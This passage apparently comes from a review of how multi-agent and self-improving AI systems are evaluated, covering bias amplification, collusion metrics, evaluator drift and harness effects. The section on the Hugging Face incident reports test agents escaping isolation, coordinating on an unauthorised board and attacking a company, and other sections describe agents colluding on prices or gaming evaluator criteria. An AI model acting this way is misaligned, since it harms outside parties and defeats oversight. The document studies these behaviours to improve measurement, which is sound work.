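Averages hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could research news, filings and operations at the same time, centralised groups raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, an error amplification of 0.57. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, where steps depend on each other, independent groups lowered success from 56.8% to 17.0%, an amplification of 1.92. In a centralised example of crafting, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked the inventory, although a single agent could do both immediately.

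Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, but some of their averages don't fit this threshold. Decentralised groups did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised groups did worse on command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34.4% of the time. Whether the work can be split into parallel parts seems to be a better predictor of whether extra agents will help.

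The study also measures redundancy, the similarity between agents' outputs. Lower redundancy isn't always better, because a majority vote requires several agents to do the same job. A metric that counted all repetition as waste would penalize the repetition that voting depends on.

### Bias that grows along a chain

A group can also strengthen a preference that was weak in its first agent. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, gave groups of agents 70 scenarios, such as deciding who should get a visa or an organ transplant. Each scenario had three candidates of different ages, genders and races. Every agent read the reasoning of those before it, then gave each candidate a percentage to show its preference, with the three percentages adding up to 100%.

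The researchers measured how uneven the division was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when one candidate gets everything. For three candidates, their formula reduces to the largest share minus the smallest, so a 60/20/20 split has a Gini of 0.4 and a 70/20/10 split has 0.6. The paper's worked example divides by a different number and gets 0.267 and 0.400, but the second value is still 1.5 times the first. The researchers then divided each layer's average Gini by the first agent's average to get a relative Gini. These are the results for groups of fully connected agents.

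| Models | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.69 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Both | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.44 |

Preferences also became more extreme in simple chains of four agents, across eight models. Giving the agents different professions or roles didn't prevent this. Telling an agent to re-examine the earlier reasoning sometimes made the preferences less uneven, but the unevenness increased again by the last agent.

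The experiment shows that agents' preferences become stronger as they read one another's reasons. It is less clear whether the agents become more biased, because the measure counts any departure from an even split as bias. The candidates ranged in age from their twenties to over 100, and age can be a legitimate consideration in a transplant. The published prompts also included instructions to consider age, race and gender. In addition, a Gini coefficient measures the size of a preference but not its direction, so a group that strongly favours an older candidate in one scenario and a younger one in the next gets a high score without favouring either age group overall.

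Counting how often each group is chosen across all the scenarios is closer to what people usually mean by measuring bias. In a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, Li and colleagues found that the final agent tended to choose younger people, women and Black people. Comparing the final agent's choices with the first agent's would show how much of this preference the chain added.

In another test, the researchers added a sentence saying that young people often accomplish innovative things. The first agent then strongly favoured the youngest visa applicant. The researchers describe the sentence as neutral, but it links age to merit, so the agent's reaction is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that later agents reinforced the choice and none corrected it.

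### Agents with different interests

So far, every agent in a group has had the same goal. When agents act for different people, one success rate can't describe the result, because a gain for one may be a loss for another. Economists use several measures for this:

- **Total welfare** is the sum of everyone's gains, W = Σuᵢ.
- **Distribution** is how those gains are divided, for example the smallest gain or the share of people who get nothing.
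- **Loss against the best joint outcome** is 1 − W/W*, where W* is the highest total available.
- **Gain from collusion** is (π − π_c) / (π_m − π_c), where π is the sellers' actual profit, π_c their profit under competition and π_m the most they could earn by acting together. It is 0 under full competition and 1 under full collusion.

Suppose two agents set prices for competing shops. Each can choose a high or a low price.

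| Prices | Shop A | Shop B | Customers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both high | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| A low, B high | 8 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Both low | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 |

Each shop earns more with a low price, whether the other shop's price is high (8 instead of 6) or low (3 instead of 1). Under competition, both therefore choose low prices. If the agents instead both set high prices in 60% of rounds and low prices in the rest, each shop earns 4.8 on average, and the gain from collusion is (4.8 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 0.6. Total welfare is 14.8, which is 7.5% below the best outcome, and the customers' gain falls from 10 to 5.2.

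Leaving the customers out reverses the conclusion. The best total for the shops alone is 12, and moving from low prices towards high ones raises their total from 6 to 9.6. An evaluation that measured only whether each agent increased its owner's profit would record two successes. Testers therefore have to decide whose gains count before they measure welfare. A high gain from collusion also doesn't prove that the agents coordinated, since two copies of one model might both choose high prices without contact. Changing one agent and observing the other, as in the preceding section, would help to distinguish coordination from independent choice.

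Kim, Garg and colleagues studied distribution with real language models by simulating a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, the average applicant gets five interviews however the firms rank people. The first and last figures in the right-hand column follow from arithmetic, and the middle one is the simulation's result.

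| How firms rank applicants | Average interviews | Applicants with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, each firm separately | 5 | 0.3% |
| With randomly chosen language models | 5 | about 20% |
| All with the same model | 5 | 75% |

The total is the same in every row, so only a measure of distribution can distinguish the rows. However, exclusion isn't necessarily an error. If every firm judged applicants perfectly by the same criteria, they would all interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. A better measure of harm would count exclusions only among applicants whom people had judged suitable. The simulated firms didn't respond to one another, so the experiment doesn't test for collusion.

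### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records on behalf of the research organisation METR. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

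A score for each agent's task would not have shown this. Several counts for the whole group did:

- the number of agents in contact, which should have been zero and passed 50 within hours of the first message
- the number of messages per hour, sorted by subject, which peaked on 11 July
- the share of messages and files about the attack, which reached roughly 60% that afternoon
- the share of assignments that came from a single agent, about 10% during its active periods.

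Wijk and colleagues compiled these counts afterwards, so the counts didn't serve as a live warning. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and describe those agents as often unreliable. The first count is the simplest to monitor because any exchange between agents that are supposed to be isolated is a warning, so testers don't need a baseline. It has to be a total, because the agents on the board were a small minority of those launched and an average over all of them would have made the activity look minor.

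### Whether final success is enough

A buyer might reply that only the final result matters. If a group of agents handles refunds correctly, the shop has little reason to care how many messages they exchanged.

The study by Kim, Gu and colleagues supports this view more strongly than its conclusions suggest. A model that predicted success from only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results. Adding the single-agent score, all the process measures and their interactions raised this to 37.3%, while the figure varied by 17 points between parts of the data. The paper describes the full model's AIC, a standard measure that penalises complexity, as the best, but it was −236.3 against −238.8 for the simple model, and lower is better.

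Process measures haven't yet been shown to predict success. They are more useful for measuring what a success rate leaves out, most clearly the resources a group uses. Centralised groups succeeded about as often as one agent but took nearly four times as many turns. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, makes the same point about the benchmarks developers commonly use for groups, most of which were designed for single agents. A pass rate on such a benchmark doesn't measure token use, redundant turns or what happened when an agent got stuck.

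*Beyond Task Success* tested pairs of agents in a cooking game where either agent could finish the task alone. Pairs with high success rates often took redundant actions and answered each other's requests late or never. These failures do little harm when one agent can do all the work. They would matter more in a version that required both agents, but the success rate from the easier version would not reveal them.

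Final success also leaves out anyone outside the task, such as the customers in the pricing game or Hugging Face. A broader definition of success could include them, along with the cost. The buyer would then be largely right, and process measures would mainly help find the cause of a bad result.

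## When the evaluator itself changes

Most of the measures described so far compare scores from two dates or two conditions, which works only if the evaluator would give the same output the same score both times. If a vendor updates the evaluator between measurements, then forgetting, safety regression and coupling can appear to change even though the agents have not.

### Four causes of a changed score

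Suppose the average mark for a shop's agent falls from 0.82 in March to 0.76 in June. The agent may have got worse, or the evaluator may have become stricter. The measurement may also have failed, for instance because a program recorded unreadable marks as zeros. A rise in the average could also mean that the agent has learned to get higher marks from the evaluator without doing its job any better.

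If the shop saved its March answers, it can have the June evaluator mark them again. The change in the average then splits into two parts:

E_June(June answers) − E_March(March answers) = [E_June(June answers) − E_June(March answers)] + [E_June(March answers) − E_March(March answers)].

If the June evaluator gives the March answers 0.77, the second bracket is −0.05 and the first is −0.01. The evaluator therefore accounts for five-sixths of the fall, provided customers asked similar questions in both months. The first bracket can't distinguish better work from work that merely scores well with the evaluator. To tell them apart, the shop needs marks from people or from a check whose results never fed back into the agent.

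| Cause | Old answers, marked again | People's blind marks for old and new answers | Logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System changed | Same marks as before | Move with the score | Normal |
| Evaluator changed | Different marks | No change | Normal |
| System learned to please the evaluator | Same marks as before | No better, although the score rose | Normal |
| Measurement failed | Either | No change | Missing or unreadable results, or different test conditions |

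Several causes can act together. In a self-improving system, a stricter evaluator in April can produce a different agent by June.

Measurement errors can be large. In one evaluation reported in *MetaBench-Harness* (2026), 121 of 180 model-task pairs failed because of the answer's format, such as an explanation wrapped around the answer, rather than faulty reasoning. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a model whose score appeared to rise from 0.330 to 0.386 over ten rounds of harness changes, but those scores came from different days and machines. On the same machine on the same night, the new harness scored 0.019 higher than the old one, a difference within the range of chance. In another run, a bug had prevented three of the accepted changes from ever executing.

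### Anchors and a running test

Li automates the re-marking of old answers for a product in continuous use. The method has five steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 answers that people have already marked. Nothing that later happens to the product can change these anchors.
2. At every fifth live item, the current evaluator also marks one anchor, drawn at random. A program records the gap between this mark and the human mark.
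3. A running test compares these gaps with the average gap at the start.
4. Another running test watches the evaluator's marks on live items for a fall, separately for each topic and marking criterion.
5. A rule combines the two tests into a verdict of "none", "system" or "judge" (the evaluator).

The running test on the anchors works like a series of bets that the evaluator has changed. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

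1 + λ(q − g),

where q is the starting gap, g is the new gap (both rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and λ is the stake, chosen using only earlier results. This version bets that the evaluator has become harsher, and a second version with the sign reversed bets that it has become more lenient. If the evaluator begins to mark every anchor 0.10 lower, the rescaled gap falls by 0.05. With a stake of 1, the capital grows by 5% per anchor and reaches 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 live items.

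If the evaluator hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the expected capital stays at 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li runs ten such bets, one in each of two directions for each of five marking criteria, and raises an alarm when the capital in any of them reaches 100. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however often the team looks at the results. Ordinary significance tests don't have this property. When Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation, it raised an alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

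The verdict is "none" if neither test raises an alarm. It is "judge" if the anchor test raises an alarm before the live test does, or within a set number of items after the live test's alarm (the guard window). Otherwise, it is "system".

Li sets the error level of each test at 10%. If only the product changes, the chance of wrongly attributing the change to the evaluator is therefore at most 10%, and if nothing changes, the chance of any alarm is at most 20%. There is no such limit on the chance of attributing an evaluator change to the product, which happens when the live test raises an alarm earlier than the anchor test by more than the guard window. In a simulated evaluator change with 50 anchors, marked at every twentieth item, the method made this mistake in 48 of 60 runs.

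Li tested the method on two real changes of evaluator, using two collections with human marks, HelpSteer2 (answers from an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries). In one change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li calls this a silent version update, although it was a deliberate swap between two different models. The method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, and never wrongly attributed it to the product (a "system" verdict). However, Li acknowledges that this error was unlikely, because the new evaluator was more lenient and the live test detects only falling marks.

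The other change, which is a better test, kept the same evaluator model, but Li told it to grade more strictly so that the product appeared to get worse. The table shows how many of the 120 runs ended with the product being wrongly blamed.

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

With the widest window, the method gave the intended verdict in 110 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR. (The abstract gives the TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the published table contains only 120 runs.) In half of these runs the product had also got worse, but "judge" still counted as correct because Li's rule doesn't attribute both changes at once. A team that gets this verdict therefore still has to test its product with a trusted evaluator. A verdict of "none" doesn't rule out a decline either, since the method missed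 17 of 60 real declines in the product on HelpSteer2.

The anchor test also measures only average gaps. When Flash replaced Pro, the average correctness mark on HelpSteer2 moved by less than 0.01, yet 30% of the individual marks changed. That may not matter for a dashboard of averages, but an agent that updates itself after every mark would receive quite different feedback.

This method can't detect an agent that has learned to please the evaluator, because that doesn't affect the anchors. A fault that turns the evaluator's replies into zeros would lower the anchors' marks too, so the verdict would be "judge" even if the evaluator hadn't changed.

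### The GPT-4o case

Liu's audit contains an apparently dramatic case of evaluator drift. It uses the coupling coefficient γ, the distance between the strategy weights of an agent trained on both text and visual tasks and those of an agent trained on only one type. All the runs in this table used GPT-4o as the evaluator.

| Batch, 2026 | Runs | Mean γ, text to visual | Mean γ, visual to text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
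| May | 8 | 1.176 | 1.089 |
| June | 8 | 0 in every run | 0 in every run |
| June, equal steps for wins and losses | 8 | 0 in every run | 0 in every run |
| 27 June | 5 | 1.254 | 0.948 |
| 27 June, equal steps | 5 | 1.007 | 1.114 |

The requests in the May and June batches specified the same dated version of GPT-4o and went through a proxy service called api2d. Liu checked that the procedure and the model name had not changed, and concluded that an unannounced model update was the only plausible explanation. The audit presents this as evidence that measurements made with a vendor's model can become invalid within weeks. It supports the claim with a p-value below 0.0001, which shows that the batches differ but doesn't identify the cause.

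Strong coupling returned on 27 June under the same model name, through another service, DMXAPI. Liu takes these runs as confirmation that version drift caused the earlier zeros. But if a silent update removed the coupling, it must have been reversed by 27 June, unless the two services were supplying different models under one name.

The printed update rule allows a further check, which Liu does not make. Each round multiplies one weight by 1.08 or 0.96 and rescales the rest, so every round changes the weights. The single-task weights come from 30 rounds and the crossed weights from 60. For γ to be exactly 0, the two sets must be identical. Because no combination of 1.08s and 0.96s multiplies to 1, that requires every strategy to have the same number of extra wins, and the same number of extra losses, in the longer run. The 30 extra rounds would have to divide evenly among 11 strategies, which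 is impossible. (The minimum weight of 0.001 doesn't affect this, since no weight can get that low in 60 rounds.)

If the code instead used the additive rule, as the published weights suggest, exact equality would be possible but extremely unlikely in even one run. Complete collapse onto one strategy doesn't explain it either, because γ would still be about 0.09 if the same strategy won every round of every phase.

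An exact zero is easy to get if nothing updates the weights. All 11 strategies then stay at 1/11 throughout, and every distance between them is 0. This would happen if calls to the evaluator failed, or if the program couldn't read the verdicts, and it skipped those rounds. (Counting them as losses would still have moved the weights.)

Two other results in Liu's papers make this explanation more likely. The first is the GPT-4o run that the audit excluded as a data error because its accuracy and Preference Collapse Index were both 0. An index of 0 means the weights were all equal, as they are before any update. The June runs could have had the same fault, but the audit keeps them as its main finding.

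The other result concerns the evaluator Qwen-plus. Liu's first paper reports that this experiment stopped after 7 of 30 planned runs because of an unpaid account, and that the 5 valid runs had average coefficients of 1.119 and 0.988. The audit lists 30 runs with averages of 0.187 and 0.165, 83% of them with zero coupling. Five runs at the earlier averages plus 25 zeros give these figures (5 × 1.119 / 30 = 0.187, 5 × 0.988 / 30 = 0.165 and 25 / 30 = 83%), so the audit appears to have counted runs that never took place as zeros. It then suggests that evaluation pipelines in general may show strong coupling in small batches and almost none in large ones.

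GPT-4o could still have changed. An update might have made it explain its choice at length where it used to name a winner, so the program could no longer read its verdicts. That would be real evaluator drift, but the zeros would still result from a failed measurement, not from a lack of coupling between the agents. The question should be easy to settle because, according to the audit, Liu stored the June weights. If they all equal 1/11, they were never updated. Re-submitting some answer pairs from May would have shown whether GPT-4o's verdicts had changed.

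Until someone does this, failed measurement is the better explanation. *EPC* describes its reference values from May and June as stale for current versions of GPT-4o, but the averages from 27 June lie within the range of the individual May runs.

### Twenty-nine zeros in thirty runs

When DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers, 29 of the 30 runs gave exact zeros, which Liu took as a sign of immunity to coupling. These runs also compared weights after 30 and 60 rounds, so the printed rule can't produce those zeros either.

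The audit suggests instead that DeepSeek-chat may have been unable to tell the answers apart. But an evaluator that must pick a winner between answers it can't tell apart acts like a coin flip, and coin flips change the weights. In ten separate runs, self-evaluation concentrated the weights about as much as coin flips did, so it evidently does change them when the loop is working.

Only the first run had a non-zero result, with coefficients of 0.996 and 0.683. If one run in 30 differed at random, there would be a 1 in 30 chance that it was the first. A program that worked once and then stopped receiving or reading verdicts would produce this order. If that happened, the experiment has only one usable run, which shows strong coupling. The advice to prefer self-evaluation because it protects against coupling has no support until someone checks the logs to see how many verdicts each run received.

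### Weighting verdicts by confidence

Even an unchanged evaluator can push an agent around with verdicts it is barely sure of. Liu (2026), in *Calibrating the Evaluator*, tests a remedy. Instead of naming the better answer, the evaluator states the probability c that the agent's answer beats the baseline answer, and the weight of the strategy changes by

0.08 × (2c − 1).

A probability of 1 adds 0.08 to the weight, a probability of 0.55 adds only 0.008, and a probability of 0.5 leaves it unchanged. About 31% of the judgements fell between 0.4 and 0.6, and the ordinary rule would have counted each of these as a full win or loss.

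Over five seeds (repeated runs with different random choices), mean γ fell from 0.924 to 0.744 (20%) for text to visual and from 1.580 to 0.806 (49%) for visual to text. The abstract and the results table name DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent and GLM5.2 as the evaluator, but the description of the experiment names DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o. The paper also gives the size of the effect as 20% to 49% in some places and 23% to 31% in others. The figures in the table support the wider range, but they don't establish which models were used.

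The old and new rules also differ in more than their use of confidence. As printed, the old rule multiplies the weight, while the new one adds to it. The old rule also takes larger steps after wins than after losses, while the new one treats them equally. Liu controlled for this second difference by counting wins and losses equally without using confidence. This alone lowered the visual-to-text coefficient from 1.580 to 1.024, which is 72% of the whole reduction. The confidence-weighted figures in the control are the same 0.744 and 0.806 as before, so the control isn't an independent repetition.

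A lower γ is not necessarily an improvement, because an agent that ignored its evaluator completely would have a γ of 0. Confidence weighting shrinks most of the steps, and smaller steps leave the weights closer to where they started whether or not the confidence is informative. Shuffling the stated probabilities among the rounds would test whether smaller steps alone explain the drop, since it would keep the step sizes but break their connection to the answers. If γ fell just as much, confidence would have contributed nothing. The experiment would also need to measure accuracy to show whether the agent learned better strategies or just learned less.

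### When the metric evolves too

Developers sometimes change the evaluator deliberately, because a fixed metric stops being useful once a system satisfies everything it checks. Further optimisation may then only exploit the metric's gaps. For example, a report-writing agent that earns marks for citing sources can gain more by adding irrelevant citations. Changing the metric can close such gaps, but the agent's score may then rise because the criteria have become easier to satisfy. *DecoEvo*, which presents a method for improving an agent and its marking criteria together, warns of this risk when new criteria are selected using the agent's own score.

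*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves a metric along with an agent's skills for tasks that have no reliable metric. The metric combines small detectors that each look for one kind of flaw. A search program varies the combination and favours versions that agree with the known correct verdicts on ten reference items. It also uses the detectors' consensus on unlabelled outputs. A held-out set, which the search never reads, serves as an audit.

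Zhang and colleagues tested the method on programming, database queries and report writing. Skills learned with the evolved metric achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same learning process produced with correct answers or the best available marking criteria. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the reference items, the metric degenerated until it detected nothing useful.

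The held-out set makes it harder for a metric to pass the audit just because it has memorised its reference items, but a small set leaves much uncertainty. A metric that matched human judgments on all ten fresh items could still disagree with them in up to 26% of cases (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). The audit also becomes less informative if developers use it repeatedly to choose between metrics, because they then select for success on those particular items.

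A more serious limit of a fixed held-out set is that the agent's new skills produce outputs unlike the ones people marked. In the report-writing task, the agent did learn skills that exploited the marking criteria, and an independent judge exposed the problem. A single detector fixed it, and a judge that took the task into account then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. This supports outside checks more than it supports a fixed held-out set. Having people mark a sample of the agent's latest outputs would keep that set relevant.

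*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) restricts when the evaluator may change. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), the evaluator stays fixed during each phase, and a new one can replace it at a checkpoint only if it does better on trusted examples with known answers. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores. Scores are therefore comparable within a phase but not between phases. To measure progress over the whole run, testers would have to save a snapshot of the system from each phase and score them all with the same evaluator. *The Red Queen hypothesis* reports that AI-written papers had acceptance rates 1.78 to 1.86 times higher with this method, but the panel that accepted them consisted of AI agents.

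In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and let the evaluator evolve without outside feedback. A fixed reviewer compares the old and proposed evaluators twice on the same outputs, swapping their order, and adopts the proposed one only if it wins both times. The task requirements never change, and after each task the system erases everything the agent and evaluator have learned, so errors can't accumulate across tasks. The researchers scored the final outputs with the benchmark's own checks, which were hidden from the system.

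On 600 office-workflow tasks, the method completed 37.0% with an evolving evaluator and 35.4% with a fixed one. The 1.6-point difference is about one standard error over three runs, so it could be due to chance, although the evolving evaluator also led to better results on the other two sets of tasks. A different method that received the real benchmark scores while it worked completed 42.6%. The gain from letting the evaluator evolve was therefore small compared with the remaining 5.6-point gap between using internal judgements and using reliable outside feedback.

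## Proposals for a common standard and the obstacles to it

A buyer can compare two self-improving systems only if both developers report the same measures and calculate them in the same way, and there is no agreement to do so. According to *EPC*, the July 2026 protocol for measuring an evaluator's influence, studies in that small field cannot be compared because each uses its own variant of the procedure, tasks and formulas.

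### Three lists of measures

Gao and colleagues group the measures for self-improving agents under five goals: adaptivity (improving with experience), retention (keeping what the agent has learned), generalisation (coping with new kinds of task), efficiency and safety.

This is closer to a checklist than a standard, because each goal has several measures, which can give conflicting results. Safety alone has six. One of them, completion under policy, is the share of tasks the agent finishes without breaking a rule. In the earlier example, the agent's violation rate per attempt rose from 8% to 12%, but its completion under policy also rose, from 32% to 48%, because it finished 60 of 100 tasks instead of 40. A developer who can choose the measure can report completion under policy and say the agent became safer.

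For efficiency, Gao and colleagues propose the cost per gain:

cost per gain = total cost / (performance gain + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If an agent uses 10 million tokens and doesn't improve, the result is 1 billion when ε is 0.01 and 10 billion when ε is 0.001, a tenfold difference that comes only from the choice of constant.

The same survey shows that little of the testing in 2025 matched these goals. Of the 34 benchmarks it lists, four follow an agent over a long run and three test retention. None of the five goals concerns the effect of one agent on another.

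Gao and colleagues also ask developers to disclose who chose the agent's tasks, where its feedback came from and how often people intervened. A web-browsing agent called WebRL raised its success rate from 4.8% to 42.4% by practising on tasks it had generated from its own failures. The same gain would be weaker evidence of self-improvement if engineers had picked the tasks.

A second list comes from Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that keep learning after delivery. It centres on recovery from a change, such as a worn joint or a new gripper, and has four measures:

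- **Adaptation rate** is 1/Δ, where Δ is the number of update steps the robot needs to get back to within a margin ε of its earlier performance.
- **Transient cost** is the total performance lost along the way.
- **Forgetting rate** is the average gap between the robot's best past score on each skill and its present score.
- **Safety-regression rate** is the share of update steps at which the robot is outside its permitted limits.

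Suppose a robot succeeds at 80% of its tasks. Engineers replace its gripper, and its success rate over the next four steps is 50%, 65%, 73% and 77%. With a margin of 10%, it has recovered once it reaches 72%. That happens two steps after the first low score, so the adaptation rate is 0.5 and the transient cost is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.52. With a margin of 5%, the target is 76%, the adaptation rate falls to 0.33 and the transient cost rises to 0.55. A robot that never drops below the target performs best, but its Δ is 0, so its adaptation rate is undefined.

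Transient cost is a useful addition because the measures of learning and forgetting described earlier don't record how badly a system performs while it is still learning. But slow recovery can also mean that the change was hard, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, so a fair comparison has to put both robots through the same change.

The third proposal, from Liu, is for agents that learn from another model's verdicts. Developers would report the Preference Collapse Index (PCI) and the coupling matrix Γ alongside task performance, and use at least two evaluators from different model families. In a later audit, Liu also recommends reporting the evaluator's version and date and repeating the measurement every month.

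| Question | Gao and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Liu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How fast does it learn? | Success by step, adaptation speed | Adaptation rate, transient cost | – |
| What does it forget? | Forgetting, backward transfer | Forgetting rate | – |
| Does it cope with new tasks? | Scores on unfamiliar tasks | – | – |
| What does learning cost? | Tokens, time, steps, cost per gain | – | – |
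| Is it safe? | Six measures | Safety-regression rate | – |
| Have its habits narrowed? | – | – | PCI |
| Does one task or agent affect another? | Backward transfer, for tasks only | – | Γ |

Liu's two numbers are the weakest part of that proposal, because the PCI doesn't distinguish good habits from bad ones and any mutual influence crosses the warning threshold based on Γ. The advice to use two evaluators is still sound. If repeated runs settle on "step by step" under one evaluator and "synthesis" under another, at least one of those habits reflects the evaluator more than the tasks.

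### The EPC protocol

*EPC* turns Liu's four-phase procedure into a specification that another laboratory could follow. It fixes the baseline strategy, the number of rounds per phase (30), the step size for each update and the minimum weight. Testers may choose their own models, strategies and tasks, but they must use at least eight tasks of each type and publish the strategies and tasks word for word. Any other change requires a label, such as "AltLR" for different step sizes. A test suite with simulated evaluators checks that a new program calculates the same γ and Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) as the original from the same inputs.

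Every measurement produces a manifest, a machine-readable file that records the protocol version, the evaluator, the model that writes the answers, the settings, the tasks, the strategies and the results of each run. The entry for the evaluator includes its exact version, the service that supplied it and the date.

A short label identifies each set of reference values. In "v1.2-GPT4o-0806", the 1 is the version of the protocol, the 2 marks the second set of measurements, and the rest names the evaluator and its release of 6 August 2024. The label omits the service that supplied the evaluator and the model that wrote the answers, so readers have to check the manifest to tell whether two results with the same label are comparable.

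The first reference values date from 27 May to 27 June 2026, and *EPC* warns that they will expire. But if the earlier papers describe their update rule correctly, the values already don't follow the protocol's additive rule. *EPC* also says every value should be dated because GPT-4o's coupling fell between May and June, but the table row it cites is for a different evaluator, qwen-plus, and the June figures are missing.

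The rule for unreadable verdicts causes a more serious problem. If a program can't read a verdict as "A" or "B", it records a tie and leaves the weights unchanged. The reference settings limit the evaluator to 10 tokens, so a model that begins with an explanation may be cut off before it states its choice. If this happens in every round, γ is exactly 0, but the guide to interpreting results doesn't list unread verdicts among the causes of frequent zeros. The protocol requires testers to report the share of ties, but its reference tables omit it. Testers could avoid the problem by discarding any run with too few readable verdicts.

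The guide also calls a γ above 0.5 "substantial" coupling. The earlier estimate for unrelated coin-flip runs was about 0.82, so an evaluator with no preferences would exceed that threshold. Adding a coin-flip comparison to every manifest would take almost no compute, because it requires no model calls.

### Shared numbers or measures for each use

The main argument for a few shared metrics is that they prevent a developer from choosing the most flattering measure after seeing the results. They also build up a record of comparable scores over time. A shop can tell whether a forgetting score of 6 points is high only if other developers have scored their systems with the same formula.

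The argument against a common standard is that the same number can be good in one use and bad in another. Shared errors, for example, help a chain of agents but harm a majority vote. Developers can also improve their score on a shared metric without improving the system, for instance by rejecting every update. A hospital and a games company would have little reason to accept the same trade-off between forgetting and learning.

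A common standard can meet both arguments by specifying what developers record and leaving the choice of measure open. For each snapshot, test item and attempt, the developer would publish whether the system succeeded, whether it broke a rule, how many tokens it used and which evaluator judged it. A hospital could then calculate forgetting with its own weights, and a researcher could recalculate it with equal weights.

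*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for agents' test results that could carry part of this record. It defines three commands and one type of result, with three graded fields and one ungraded field. The format is deliberately small because other developers are more likely to adopt something they can rebuild themselves. It is still experimental and has no policy for changing the format or retiring old versions, which it would need to keep records comparable for years.

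### One name for different quantities

Even developers who agree to report "forgetting" may report different things. Gao and colleagues give two formulas, in which J[i,j] is the score on task i after the agent has learned j tasks, and t is the number learned so far:

forgetting = average over earlier tasks of (highest J[i,j] since learning task i − J[i,t])

backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of (J[i,t] − J[i,i]).

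Suppose an agent scores 60 on refund questions when it finishes practising them, 70 a month later and 65 at the end. The first formula gives 5 points of forgetting, because the score has fallen from its peak of 70. The second gives an improvement of 5 points. Chen and colleagues measure forgetting from the end of practice and count gains as zero, so their definition gives zero forgetting.

The first formula also makes forgetting appear to grow with the number of tests, because the highest of several scores is usually a lucky one. If a system never changes and each test has a standard error of 2.4 points, the formula gives about 2.5 points of forgetting after four tests and 3.7 after ten. Nguyen and colleagues' forgetting rate has the same bias because it also uses the highest past score.

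Their safety-regression rate is the share of steps a robot spends outside its limits, whereas "regression" has so far meant a change between two snapshots. A robot that is outside its limits in 5% of steps both before and after adapting has a safety-regression rate of 5% and a safety regression of 0. The abbreviation EPC has also changed meaning, from "Evaluator Preference Collapse" in Liu's papers of May and June 2026 to "Evaluator Preference Coupling" in the July protocol.

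Publishing the formula helps, but a small worked example with the expected answer helps more. If a tester's program returns 0 for the refund scores above and the expected answer is 5, the tester knows at once that the program and the standard define the metric differently. The EPC test suite already includes such examples for γ and JSD.

### The harness can matter more than the model

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. A reader who saw only one score would think either that the test was nearly solved or that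 the model still failed on more than a third of it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* by running three models in three harnesses on the same 100 programming tasks. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved harness compressed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full harness did this too, but also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

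| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model ranked first in one of the three harnesses. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Zhang and colleagues compared every pair of models across every pair of harnesses, and the two models' order reversed in 6 of 9 comparisons, the most possible with three harnesses.

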